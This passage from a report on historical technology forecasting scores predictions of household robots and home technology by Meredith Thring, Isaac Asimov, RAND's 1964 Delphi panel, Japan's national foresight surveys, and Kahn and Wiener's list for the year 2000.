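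Robot vacuums are now common, but most people don't have one. In February 2026, 13% of American adults said they had one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The question was about devices that use AI, so the figure may leave out some owners of simpler models. YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners*, a survey of 1,070 adults, found 15%. In Germany, 26 million people, nearly a third of the population, have a robot at home that vacuums, cleans windows or mows, according to *Ein Drittel gibt Haushaltsrobotern Namen* (2026), a survey by Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association.

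Makers shipped 32.72 million cleaning robots of all kinds in 2025, 20.1% more than the year before, according to IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026). American buyers may have fewer to choose from because of a US government ban on foreign robots, as Chinese brands dominate several parts of the market. Existing machines will keep working under the ban, according to McMahon's *What Does the Ban on Foreign Robots Mean for My Robot Vacuum?* (August 2026). If Conniff meant that most wives would have RCA's system, his forecast has still not come true after 67 years.

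Floor cleaning was probably automated first because a machine can do it badly and still be useful. A robot that misses a patch will most likely cross it on a later pass, so it doesn't need to track its position. It can take an hour and a half over a job that a person does in ten minutes, because nobody has to be there. It also works in a house without alterations, whereas the appliances in the Miracle Kitchen supposedly needed tracks under the floor. It still required electronics cheap enough for a household product, which is a large part of why it took until 2001.

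Handling dishes is harder to automate than vacuuming, mainly because a robot has to grip dishes one at a time without breaking them, while a robot vacuum only has to drive over dirt on a flat surface. Whirlpool's scriptwriters seem to have sensed the difficulty. When their self-propelled cart rolls up to the table after lunch, the hostess loads the dirty dishes onto it herself.

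## The robot housemaids of Meredith Thring and Isaac Asimov in the 1960s

In the early 1960s the British engineer Meredith Thring built a machine to lift cups and mugs off a table, a job that Whirlpool's kitchen had left to the hostess. Thring wanted a general-purpose robot to do all routine housework, and in 1966 he said the only obstacle was money. In 1964 Isaac Asimov, an American science-fiction writer known for his robot stories, had imagined a similar machine 50 years in the future.

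Neither Thring nor Asimov invented the idea of a robot housemaid. Gizmodo's *Closer Than We Think! Robot Housemaid (1959)* reprints a newspaper strip that predicted a robot that would cook, set and clear the table, wash the dishes and put them away. The strip credited the "mechanical maid" to Sundberg-Ferar, the design firm that had worked on Whirlpool's kitchen.

### Thring's table-clearing robot

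Thring's machine was a working model that cleared mugs and cups from a table. According to *1962 – Table-Clearing Robot*, a page on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, it had one sensor for sight and two for touch, and it worked in four steps:

1. A photoelectric "eye" detected a mug, and the machine steered its hand towards it.
2. Pressure sensors controlled the hand as it closed, so that it held the mug firmly.
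3. The arm drew back and put the mug on a turntable on top of the machine.
4. The turntable rotated, which moved the mug out of the way and made room for the next one.

Thring meant the model to test whether the principles behind a housework robot were feasible with the technology of the day. The 1962 date may belong to an earlier version, since the photographs show a second model, which a film crew recorded at an inventors' exhibition in London in January 1969.

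The model showed that a machine could find an object and grip it without a person steering. But it did not have to tell a mug from a vase, because anything the eye detected went onto the turntable. A robot in a real house has to do much more. The University of Birmingham, describing its own robotics research, gives the example of fetching someone's favourite mug, which requires the robot to distinguish mugs from jugs and jars, pick out the right one, work out where its owner probably left it, and get there without knocking things over or crushing the cat.

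Thring also worked on getting the robot around the house. *1963c – Two-Legged Walker*, another Cyberneticzoo page, reprints part of a *New Scientist* report of 7 March 1963 on his plans. The householder "ought to be able to turn a switch and give the robot instructions". It would then make the beds, change the sheets, dust, vacuum, lay and clear the table, and feed the washing machine. It would have to walk, because wheels could not handle stairs and the edges of carpets. Thring showed a film of a mechanism developed at Sheffield, with telescopic legs and an extending arm, that came down a flight of steps and then moved along the flat like a monkey on its knuckles. It ran on compressed air, so it could go only as far as its hose reached. In 1964 he became head of mechanical engineering at Queen Mary College in London. Queen Mary University of London's *Robotics60* says he developed a stair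 climber with a "walking wheel" there that year.

### Able Mabel and the million pounds

In 1966 the BBC's technology programme *Tomorrow's World* showed a robot called Able Mabel as an example of what robots would be like in 1976. The voice-over said she would run a bath at the right temperature, make the bed, lay out clothes and do the vacuuming, according to David Stubbs's book about the programme, which *1966 – Able Mabel* quotes.

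Able Mabel was a prop. Some parts, such as the popping eyes, seem to have been electrical, but the Cyberneticzoo page describes a black slot in the body, probably for a hidden operator to see through, and arms that the operator apparently worked from inside. To show Mabel plugging herself in to recharge, the film-makers filmed her pulling the plug out, which is far easier, and ran the film in reverse.

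Christoph Bartneck, a roboticist with about 25 years in the field, discusses the programme in his public talk *Where Are The Robots We Were Promised* (2024). According to Bartneck, Thring said that the robot was technically solvable, that he had built a scale prototype, and that he lacked only the million pounds a full first version would cost. The year 1976 came from the programme, and Thring may not have chosen it. This report still scores the forecast as his, because he more or less endorsed the date by saying on the programme that only money was missing.

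In March 1967, Thring showed Walter Cronkite what he called the first small-scale prototypes of "the maid of all work", in the CBS programme that Smithsonian Magazine transcribes. The finished machine would have to go through doors and climb stairs, but he saw no reason for it to look human. It could have three or four hands, or eyes in its feet. When it was not working, it would put itself away in a cupboard and recharge. The owner would give it instructions once, and it would store them and repeat the routine on request.

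Those instructions would include what Thring called decisions, such as not running over the baby. This was the weakest part of his plan. A machine can easily store such a rule, but it can follow the rule only if it can recognise a baby, and the table-clearing model came nowhere close to doing that. His prototypes dealt with legs and hands, and he seems to have expected the rest to follow from good instructions.

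By the date the BBC had set, there was still no robot housemaid. The Science Museum in London has a model of a domestic robot, which Thring made sometime between 1970 and 1980. It is half a metre long and made of wood, metal and paint, and the Science Museum Group catalogue lists it as *Non-working model of a proposed domestic robot*.

### Asimov's visit to 2014

Asimov published his forecast in *The New York Times* on 16 August 1964, after visiting the World's Fair in New York. The General Electric pavilion there showed electrical appliances in scenes set in 1900, 1920, 1940 and 1960. In *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*, Asimov (1964) regretted that the scenes stopped at the present and described the next one himself, warning, "I don't know, but I can guess."

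Asimov wrote that robots would "neither be common nor very good" in 2014, but that they would exist. IBM might exhibit a robot housemaid, "large, clumsy, slow-moving", that could pick things up, arrange them, clean and work various appliances. Visitors would scatter rubbish on the floor for the fun of watching it sort what to throw away from what to keep. General Electric would show a sleek robot that did everything briskly, but only in a 3-D film. Gardening robots would also have appeared.

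The kitchen Asimov predicted resembled the ones that manufacturers were exhibiting. Units would prepare "automeals", making coffee and toast, cooking eggs and grilling bacon. A family could order breakfast the night before for a set time, and half-prepared lunches and dinners would be stored in the freezer. He suspected that people would still want a small corner for cooking by hand, especially when they had company. Appliances would "of course" have no cords, because they would run on long-lived radioisotope batteries.

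Unlike Thring, Asimov based his forecast of robots on progress in computers. IBM had no robots at the 1964 fair, but it had a computer that translated Russian into English, and Asimov asked what might be possible in 50 years if machines were already that smart. He predicted that much smaller computers would serve as robots' brains. He was right that computers would shrink, but he did not explain how a robot would handle objects such as eggs.

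### How the two forecasts scored

The table scores Asimov's household items and Thring's robot. Asimov was forecasting 50 years ahead, so anything that arrived between 2002 and 2026 counts as on time. For the housemaid, a working demonstration is enough, because Asimov predicted an exhibit, not a product.

| Forecast | What happened | Timing mark | Form mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thring, 1966: robot for all routine housework by 1976 | General-purpose household robots on sale in 2026 | Late at best (at least 6.0) | As forecast, at best |
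| Asimov, 1964: household robots exist, but are neither common nor very good | Robot vacuum cleaners on sale from 2001 | Early (0.74) | As forecast |
| Asimov: clumsy robot housemaid on exhibit | Laboratories demonstrated such robots in 2010 | On time (0.92) | As forecast |
| Asimov: gardening robots appear | Robot lawnmowers on sale before 2014 | Early or on time (at most 1.0) | As forecast |
| Asimov: kitchen unit that cooks breakfast to order | Separate machines do parts of the job | Not yet (at least 1.24) | None |
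| Asimov: appliances without cords | Many small ones use rechargeable batteries, but large ones plug in | Not yet (at least 1.24) | Different |
| Asimov: few routine jobs that people do better than machines | People still do most housework by hand | Not yet (at least 1.24) | None |

The robot that best fits Asimov's description is the PR2, a two-armed machine on wheels, roughly the size of a person, made by the Californian company Willow Garage. In 2010 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had one fold towels it had not handled before, at about 25 minutes a towel, and Willow Garage's staff had one fetch beer from a refrigerator. The PR2 fits "slow-moving" very closely, but "general picking-up" only loosely, because it did these jobs one at a time and after a good deal of preparation.

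The robots that people could buy were also "neither common nor very good." Faith D'Aluisio, a writer on robots, tried the Roomba soon after its launch and reported in *I, Robot* (2003) that it coped in a fairly clean, uncluttered room and had a dustbin the size of a shirt pocket. Robot vacuums are better now, but only a minority of homes have one.

The last row of the table counts heavily against Asimov. In the same essay he wrote that by 2014 there would be few routine jobs that a machine could not do better than any human being, so people would become "a race of machine tenders". He did not reconcile this with his prediction of a robot housemaid so clumsy that crowds would gather to watch it tidy a floor. Readers who remember only the line about robots will think him a more cautious forecaster than the whole essay shows.

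### What later reviewers made of Asimov

Several publications revisited the essay in 2014, the year it tried to predict. Smithsonian magazine's *What Isaac Asimov Thought 2014 Would Look Like* called a few of its predictions "nearly spot-on", including the half-prepared meals in the freezer. The frozen-meal prediction deserves little credit, because frozen dinners were already on sale when Asimov wrote.

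Scientific American's *Asimov’s Predictions from 1964* (2014) credited Asimov with predicting "single-duty household robots", while admitting that he had not exactly named the Roomba. His gardening robots fit that description, but his robot housemaid had many duties, so the credit is partly for a machine he did not describe. The magazine classed some of his other ideas, such as moving pavements in city centres, as feasible but not commonplace. One of the article's lessons is that nearly every technology takes longer than science-fiction writers imagine. That is true of his moon colonies, but his household robots arrived slightly earlier than he predicted.

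Gizmodo's *Asimov's 2014 Predictions Were Shockingly Conservative For 1964* offers a less flattering explanation. It argues that Asimov proposed nothing that popular futurism had not already promised, and that he did well because he toned those promises down. He expected vehicles that hovered a foot or two off the ground, for instance, where others had promised flying cars. The article still considers the housemaid passage wildly optimistic, but his hedge about robots in general exactly right.

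### Why the novelist's dates held up better

Asimov scored better than Thring mostly because he allowed five times as long. If Thring had said 50 years, the robots on sale in 2026 would give him a ratio of 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, which is on time. If Asimov had expected his clumsy exhibit within ten years, his ratio would have been 46 ÷ 10 = 4.6. The ratio favors long forecasts, which explains some of the gap, but Asimov also does better on a plain count of years. His housemaid came four years early, and Thring's is at least 50 years late. Asimov was writing about a fair and chose a round anniversary, so his long lead time doesn't show special insight.

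Asimov also claimed less than Thring, since he predicted only a slow machine on a stand while Thring predicted one that could run a house. A weaker claim alone would not have made Thring's forecast accurate, because he would still have scored 44 ÷ 10 = 4.4 if he had promised only a clumsy exhibit by 1976. But among Asimov's own forecasts, which all had the same 50 years to come true, the weaker claims do seem to have been more accurate. He was right when he wrote that something would exist or would "have made their appearance", and wrong when he wrote that every appliance would have lost its cord.

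Another possible reason is that Thring had a project to promote. Bartneck argues that people who fund research want to hear optimistic forecasts, and he admits that his own grant applications are full of promises he cannot be sure of. Thring needed a million pounds, so he had a reason to make the robot sound close. Later forecasts fit this pattern. In 1990 Richard Pawson of Personal Robots Ltd expected a general-purpose home robot within eight years, according to the programme notes for the BBC's *Electric Avenue*. In 2004 Martin Smith, chairman of Britain's Cybernetics Society, told The Independent that a humanoid able to work around the house was 50 to 100 years away. If the robots on sale in 2026 count, the wait was 36 years from Pawson's forecast and 22 from Smith's, so Pawson was far too optimistic and Smith too pessimistic. Four forecasters are too few to prove a rule, though, and Thring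 was probably sincere. The Science Museum records that he moved from physics to engineering to make the world a better place.

Thring's forecast was conditional on a million pounds that nobody gave him, and no one ran his experiment. But money alone has not been enough for others. Bartneck says the American robot maker Boston Dynamics worked for more than 30 years while selling hardly any robots. Its films of dancing robots are genuine, he adds, but they show the one successful take after many failures. Asimov foresaw something like this when he put General Electric's brisk, capable robot in a film and IBM's clumsy one on the exhibition floor.

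Luck played some part, but probably not a large one. Asimov would still have been on time if the first convincing demonstrations had come at any point between 2002 and 2026. He was luckier in which predictions people remembered. The same essay predicted underground suburban homes and pseudosteak made from yeast or algae, but readers quote those predictions much less often than the one about robots.

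## The RAND expert panel of 1964

In 1964 Asimov also took part in a more systematic attempt to forecast the next 50 years. He and Arthur C. Clarke, another science-fiction writer, were among 82 people who answered questionnaires for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. One of the study's six panels dealt with automation, and its members estimated dates for household robots, newspapers printed at home and translation machines. RAND hoped that pooling many opinions would give planners more dependable forecasts than one person's guess.

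### How the Delphi method produced a date

A Delphi study questions experts in several anonymous rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. RAND had developed the technique in the late 1940s. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, preferred it to a committee meeting, where people follow the majority, give in to a persuasive speaker or refuse to abandon an opinion they have stated in public. They approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who replied, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and each received four questionnaires about two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs shows how the rounds worked:

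1. The organisers asked for inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. They boiled the replies down to 49 items.
2. For each item, every expert divided 100% among a series of periods, which ran from 1965–68 to "later than 2013" and "never".
3. The organisers announced the ten items on which the panel broadly agreed and invited objections. They asked again about 17 of the others, and anyone whose date was far from the majority's had to give a reason.
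4. They sent out the majority's dates together with the dissenters' reasons, and asked for final answers.

From the percentages, the organisers worked out each expert's "50 per cent year", by which that expert gave the invention an even chance of having arrived. For example, a hypothetical expert who put 40% on the years up to 1978 and another 20% on 1978 to 1986 would reach 50% halfway through the second period, in 1982. The organisers then sorted the experts' years from earliest to latest to find the median, which is the middle year, and the quartiles, which are the years a quarter of the way in from each end. For reliable weather forecasts, the median in the second round was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988, so a quarter of the panel expected them before 1972 and a quarter after 1988.

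Repeating the questions brought the experts' forecasts closer together. The final interquartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the original, though the automation panel's was still about three-quarters as wide. This convergence does not show that the forecasts became more accurate.

Rewording a question also changed the answers. The organisers first asked the automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They next asked about a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. They then explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

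The automation panel was small, and its membership kept changing. Its members returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer's participation figures imply that 26 people completed these 54 questionnaires. Only four of them answered all four rounds, and 11 answered just one. Some were volunteers from other panels.

### The scores of the items that touch the home

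The automation panel's final list ranks 25 items by median date. "Widespread use of robot services" comes sixteenth, with a median of 1988, two places before the IQ machine. Newspapers and magazines sent by facsimile and printed at home have a median of 2005. The science panel also dated machine translation, giving 1972 for "automated language translators", while the automation panel gave 1978 for a translator with correct grammar.

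The panel made all of these forecasts in 1964. It expected household robots to be "widespread" by 1988, which this report takes to mean in half of homes. The 62 years from 1964 to 2026 are 2.58 times the 24 years the panel forecast. This report judges the other items only by whether they exist.

| Forecast | What happened | Timing mark | Form mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread household robots by 1988 | About one American adult in seven has a robot vacuum cleaner | Not yet (at least 2.58) | None |
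| Facsimile newspapers printed at home by 2005 | Newspapers on the web by 1996 | Early or on time (at most 0.78) | Different |
| Automated translators by 1972 | Free translation on the web by 1997 | Late (at most 4.1) | As forecast |
| Translator with correct grammar by 1978 | Neural-network translation on the web from 2016 | Late (about 3.7) | As forecast |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests by 1990 | Chatbots that read printed questions and diagrams from 2023 | Late (at least 2.27) | As forecast |

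The dates for translation are open to argument, because the quality improved gradually and a computer at the 1964 World's Fair was already translating Russian into English. The marks are more reliable than the exact ratios, because both forecasts were late. To be on time, the science panel's forecast needed a translator on sale to the public by 1974, and the automation panel's needed a grammatical one by 1981.

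The newspaper forecast was the most accurate, and the only one about delivering information rather than understanding language or handling objects. The panel was wrong to expect the news on paper, since most people read it on a screen, though the few who want a printed copy can make one. If the panel meant that ordinary homes would receive newspapers this way, the nearest date is about 2000, when half of American homes had a computer. The ratio is then 36 ÷ 41 = 0.88, which still counts as on time.

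The study also allows a rough check on calibration, the match between forecasters' confidence and how often their forecasts come true. Three panels, including the automation panel, also gave a date by which they were 90% confident. For items with a median no later than 2000, that date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median. If the robot item followed this pattern, the panel was 90% confident of widespread robot services by about 2007. On the same assumption, the date was about 2011 for the IQ machine and 1978 and 1989 for the two translators. All four arrived later than that or have not arrived yet, whereas only about one item in ten should be that late if the experts were well calibrated. But these are a few related items picked because they concern the home or language, so they are weak evidence of how well RAND's experts judged space travel or medicine.

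### One date for sewers and living rooms

The full wording of the robot item was "robot services for refuse collection, as household slaves, as sewer inspectors", followed by "etc." The panelists had to give a single year for at least three jobs of very different difficulty.

Remote-controlled crawlers with cameras now routinely inspect sewers, where they only have to travel along a pipe and send back pictures. A person steers them, so a strict reader might call this teleoperation rather than a robot service. In many towns, refuse trucks lift the bins with mechanical arms, though a driver usually works the controls. The household servant's job is far harder, as Thring's plans showed, and robots meant for it have only just gone on sale.

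An expert could have given a date for the easiest of the three jobs, the hardest, or some average. Feedback between rounds could not reveal the difference, since two people who both wrote 1988 might have been thinking of different machines. The organisers had sharpened the IQ question and could have split this item too. But by the last questionnaire they listed the robots among the items on which a majority had already agreed, and asked members only to note any strong disagreement.

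Gordon and Helmer do not seem to have settled on a date for household robots. Their sketch of 2000 contains the line about "many menial robot services" that Muehlhauser found too vague to score. They mention household robots only in their sketch of 2100, alongside facsimile newspapers and automated highways. If 2100 was the date, the lead time is 136 years and the forecast will be on time if the robots become common between 2066 and 2134. The 1988 date is fairer to score because it came from the panel, while the organisers wrote the sketch of 2100 themselves. They warned that this sketch described what thoughtful people found conceivable and was not a prediction. Quoting only one of the two dates can make the study look either rash or unfalsifiable.

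Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something that could only develop gradually.

### The law that the panel did not want

Almost all members of the automation panel thought unemployment from automation was a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. They proposed ten remedies and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and the chance that governments would adopt it. Retraining displaced workers and creating new kinds of employment ranked near the top. A law to protect household and service jobs from automation ranked last. The panel thought it would achieve little or nothing, considered it undesirable and gave it little chance of passing.

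Kaempffert had named legislation and union policies among the few things that could delay the house he predicted for 2000. The RAND panel dismissed that obstacle, but household robots were late anyway, for reasons that had little to do with the law. Gordon and Helmer were less sure than their experts that the jobs would need no protection. They thought robots were likely to take over many menial services, and that society might have to shield some services from automation and give them social status. Both they and the panel assumed the machines would arrive within a working lifetime.

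### RAND's own reassessments

Ten years later RAND published an attack on the Delphi method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), written for the Air Force. Sackman reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and related publications and concluded that the conventional form of the technique was unreliable and that nobody had validated it scientifically. He argued that vague questions produced ambiguous results and that respondents made snap judgments on complex issues. He found considerable evidence that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from those of laymen, and he thought the apparent consensus was group suggestion that the organisers had manipulated. He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

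The robot item supports Sackman's complaint about vague questions. The charge of manipulation is harder to support from this study, since Gordon and Helmer published their questionnaires, the spread of answers and a long list of their own mistakes. The panel also did not do especially badly on robots by the standards of the time. Its date of 1988 for the widespread use of robots was 12 years later than the BBC programme's date for Thring's machine, although Thring's date was for a first machine. But Sackman's main objection still holds, because agreement among experts is evidence about the future only if someone has checked earlier agreements against events.

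RAND revisited the study in July 2020. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, counts artificial organs, oral contraceptives, automated translators and grammar assistants among the forecasts that came true, and adds that robotics has eliminated some jobs. The failed forecasts include the control of gravity and of ageing. The experts also expected the world's population to reach about 8 billion in 2100, but it was already 7.8 billion in 2020.

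In a short, light-hearted article, Bauman checks whether the predictions came true but not when. Bauman counts automated translators as a success, although they arrived decades later than the panels predicted. Household robots are not mentioned. The closest reference is a remark that animals "aren't doing our housework yet", which refers to the idea of breeding intelligent apes and cetaceans for low-grade labour. Bauman attributes this idea to one expert, but it was on the science panel's final list with a median date, like the other items.

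### Japan's national surveys

The Japanese government adopted the method on a far larger scale. Its first national Delphi survey, in 1971, asked experts about 644 topics and drew 2,482 responses. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the surveys since the fifth. They have continued about every five years, and the twelfth ran from 2022 to 2024, according to NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024).

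The series covered home life from the start. The 1971 survey included food and housing. The second survey had a field for the home, leisure and education, and looked ahead to 2005 (Science and Technology Agency, *技術予測調査報告書の概要*, 1977). *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) gives several topics about services that people now use from home. In 1987 the experts expected a nationwide system for exchanging second-hand goods to be in widespread use by 1994. In 1992 they expected people to be using an electronic library to search for and view films, television and books by 2005.

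Yokoo presents such network services as examples of topics that came true, and notes that the experts described many of them without the word "Internet". The lead-time ratios are more mixed. Yahoo's auction site opened in Japan in 1999, so the second-hand exchange scores at least (1999 − 1987) ÷ (1994 − 1987) = 1.7, which is late. YouTube opened in 2005, the year forecast for the electronic library, and that forecast would still count as on time if widespread use took until 2008. Yokoo explains that the official reviewers did not compare forecast years with actual ones because it is often difficult to pin down when something was realised.

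The reviewers sorted each topic into "fully realised", "partially realised" or "not realised". By the time of the ninth survey, in 2009–10, about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part. In NISTEP's first assessment of the 1971 survey, the figure was 64% of the 530 topics examined. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the 530 included all the topics forecast for before 1991 but only those later ones that had already come true. A topic with a later date could therefore enter the count only as a success.

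"Partially realised" accounts for most of the 70%. In *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), the Institute for Future Engineering in Japan compares the surveys about 20 years after each took place:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
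| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics that came fully true fell with every survey, while the combined share that came fully or partly true stayed between 68% and 84% after the first survey. The partly true category includes topics of which only some parts came true and topics that came true on one interpretation but not on another. RAND's robot item would probably qualify on both grounds because of the sewer crawlers, so a Japanese panel could have counted it as a partial success, although it scores "not yet" here.

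The reasons reviewers gave for failed forecasts are more useful for judging household forecasts than the totals. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall. The first two surveys had more topics about society, and a relatively large share failed because of social problems or because too few people needed the technology, as happened with Kaempffert's waterproof living room. In communications, about 30% of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys occurred because another technology did the job first. The facsimile newspaper would belong in that group.

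The surveys also expected some advances too late. According to Yokoo's Japanese version, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), about 20 years after each survey, 20% to 30% of the topics that experts had expected to take longer than that had come true at least in part. Many of these were in the life sciences and medicine, but each new survey still put the prevention of cancer metastasis 15 to 20 years away.

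Yokoo blames some of these errors on the median, which tends to hide a far-sighted minority. The sixth survey went out just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, and its experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Further rounds may not help, because Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that repeating the questions made opinions converge, especially about dates, and made the dates later for about a fifth of the topics.

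Gordon and Helmer heard the same objection in 1964 and conceded that it was "not entirely unjustified" for their own study, because they had not pressed dissenters hard enough for reasons. Asimov may have been as cautious about robots on the automation panel as he was in his newspaper essay that August, but his answer can't be seen in the median forecast of 1988.

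## Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's list for the year 2000

In 1967, three years after the RAND study, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which forecast the next third of a century without using a panel. Kahn had worked on nuclear war strategy at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, another policy research organisation, in 1961. A biographer of Kahn later called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology. It contains a table of 100 technical innovations "very likely" by the end of the century, about ten of which would affect life at home. The table also lists laser weapons, human hibernation and artificial moons.

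### How Kahn and Wiener made the list

The list began with the Commission on the Year 2000, a group of scholars that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up in 1965 under the sociologist Daniel Bell. The commission wanted a set of likely developments as a starting point for its members' policy debates, and it asked Kahn to supply one. Kahn and Wiener first published the list in the summer of 1967, a few months before the book, in an article in *Toward the Year 2000*, a special issue of the academy's journal *Daedalus*. They thanked four people for suggestions but did not mention any survey.

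Kahn and Wiener arranged the items by how welcome they would be. They thought most people would consider the first 25 clear examples of progress. The next 25 were controversial, for example because they threatened privacy or gave governments too much power. They included the last 50 because they were interesting, and to show that it was fairly easy to list 100 important innovations that were almost certain to happen. Mechanised housekeeping is item 25, the last of the first group. The other nine household items are all in the final 50, so Kahn and Wiener probably gave them less thought than items such as nuclear reactors.

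Newspapers made the list sound more domestic than it was. In August 1967, the N.Z. Press Association's *Year 2000* reported that Americans could expect "computers and robots in the home", along with Kahn's warning that the amount of leisure could be "catastrophic". The list covers housekeeping in item 25 and robots in item 55, but no item puts a robot in a house.

### The household items

The lead time was 33 years, so an item counts as on time if it came true between late 1991 and early 2008. Three of the ten items each contain two forecasts that had different outcomes, so the table has a separate score for each forecast. The "kind" column shows whether the job involves handling information or doing physical work.

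| Item | Kind | What happened | Timing mark | Form mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25. "More mechanized" housekeeping | Physical | Microwave ovens in half of homes by about 1986 | Early (0.58) | As forecast |
| 25. "Automated" housekeeping | Physical | Robots clean some floors, but people do most other chores | Not yet (at least 1.79) | None |
| 54. Automated grocery and department stores | Physical | Amazon opened a grocery shop without checkouts in 2018 | Late at best (at least 1.55) | As forecast, at best |
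| 55. Extensive use of robots, if this includes homes | Physical | About one American adult in seven has a robot vacuum cleaner | Not yet (at least 1.79) | None |
| 70. Cheap, simple home video recording | Information | Video recorders in most homes by 1990 | Early (at most 0.70) | As forecast |
| 72. Video telephone | Information | Free video calls over the internet by 2006 | On time (at most 1.18) | Different |
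| 72. News and mail by facsimile | Information | Newspapers on the web by 1996 | Early or on time (at most 0.88) | Different |
| 75. Shared computers, paid for by use | Information | Companies sold computer time to home users by the hour from 1979 | Early (0.36) | As forecast |
| 81. Pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones" | Information | Pocket-sized mobile phones on sale from 1989 | Early (0.67) | As forecast |
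| 84. Home computer that communicates with the outside world | Information | On sale, with telephone links, by about 1980 | Early (about 0.4) | As forecast |
| 84. Home computer that "runs" the household | Both | Computers keep accounts and switch on the heating | Not yet (at least 1.79) | None |
| 86. Home education by video and computer | Information | Teaching programs on sale by the early 1980s | Early (at most 0.5) | As forecast |
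| 88. Cheap copying | Information | Home printers that also copied on sale by the late 1990s | On time (about 0.9) | As forecast |

All eight forecasts about information came true early or on time. Of the four about physical work, only "more mechanized" housekeeping did, and it could hardly have failed, because housekeeping was already becoming more mechanized. A countertop microwave went on sale the year Kahn and Wiener published. They wrote "automated or more mechanized", so the item as a whole counts as correct even if people still do nearly all the dusting and ironing. In the same issue of *Daedalus*, the political scientist Fred Iklé warned that a forecaster can make many trivial or useless predictions that turn out to be true.

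The information items may look better partly because most of them counted as fulfilled once the technology existed. The first robot vacuum cleaner did only a small part of the housekeeping, but by that standard it would make the forecast of "automated" housekeeping on time, at 34 ÷ 33 = 1.03. A stricter test for the information items would change their ratios more than the verdicts. Video recorders already pass it in the table, and home computers, which reached half of homes in about 2000, would score about 1.0.

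The accuracy of the robot item depends on the meaning of "slaved", which Kahn and Wiener put in quotation marks. Engineers of the time used "slave" for a mechanical arm that copied the movements of an operator's hand, for instance to handle radioactive material from behind a wall. If Kahn and Wiener meant such machines, they were forecasting teleoperation, and teleoperated surgical robots were reaching hospitals by about 2000. Factories also had hundreds of thousands of ordinary industrial robots by then, so Kahn and Wiener were probably right about robots in general. The "not yet" in the table applies to the forecast as newspaper readers understood it.

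The economist John Kay reviewed the list in the late 1990s in *The future is not what it used to be* and wrote that automated shops were technically feasible but "we don't want them". Two decades later Amazon opened shops where cameras and sensors replaced the cashier, but staff still stocked the shelves. Online ordering changed household shopping more. The customer does less, but someone still has to collect the goods and drive them to the door.

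Kay also faults the list for missing miniaturisation, and for imagining terminals connected to a giant central computer when people in fact bought their own computers. The second criticism is fair to item 75, but item 84, "home computers", could include machines that households owned. Kahn and Wiener listed both arrangements without choosing between them, which gave them two chances to be right.

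### Richard Albright's panel

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) is the best-known assessment of all 100 items. Eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds in various sciences independently rated each forecast on a scale from 1 to 5: "Bingo", "Okay" (a good prediction that had come true), "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What were they thinking?". Albright averaged the ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower.

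Under this threshold, an item could count as inaccurate even if most of the panel thought it had happened. If five judges rated an item "Okay" and three rated it "Not Yet", for example, the average would be 19 ÷ 8 = 2.375, and the item would count as inaccurate. Muehlhauser points out that averaging is technically wrong for such a scale because the steps between the ratings are not equal, though he doubts that this affected the overall result much.

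In the judges' view, about 45% of the 100 forecasts had come true, though individual judges gave very different totals. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, and the many uses of lasers. The four worst-rated were two kinds of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and similar purposes, and cheap ground-based missile defence. None of the ten household items is in either group. The judges agreed most about plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

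Albright then divided the list into nine fields, none of them specific to the home, and found that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct. According to the Bell Labs summary of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), no other field did better than 50%. The other eight were infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, the environment, and lifestyle.

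The gap in accuracy between the computing forecasts and the rest was probably wider than 80% versus 45%, because the 45% includes the computing forecasts. By a rough count, 15 to 20 of the 100 forecasts are clearly about computers or communication. If 80% of those were correct, they account for 12 to 16 successes, and the other 80 to 85 forecasts had 29 to 33, a success rate of 36% to 39%.

Others have scored the same list very differently. The futurist Andy Hines, surprised by the panel's low figure, deliberately graded it strictly himself. He judged that 49% of the forecasts had clearly occurred by 2000 and that another 25% were close. Rantanen (2007), who compared the list with 100 new predictions for 2007 to 2040, counted only about 20 successes, including home video recording.

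The graders judged the forecasts against the same events, so most of the difference between their grades must come from how they interpreted the wording and how strict they were.

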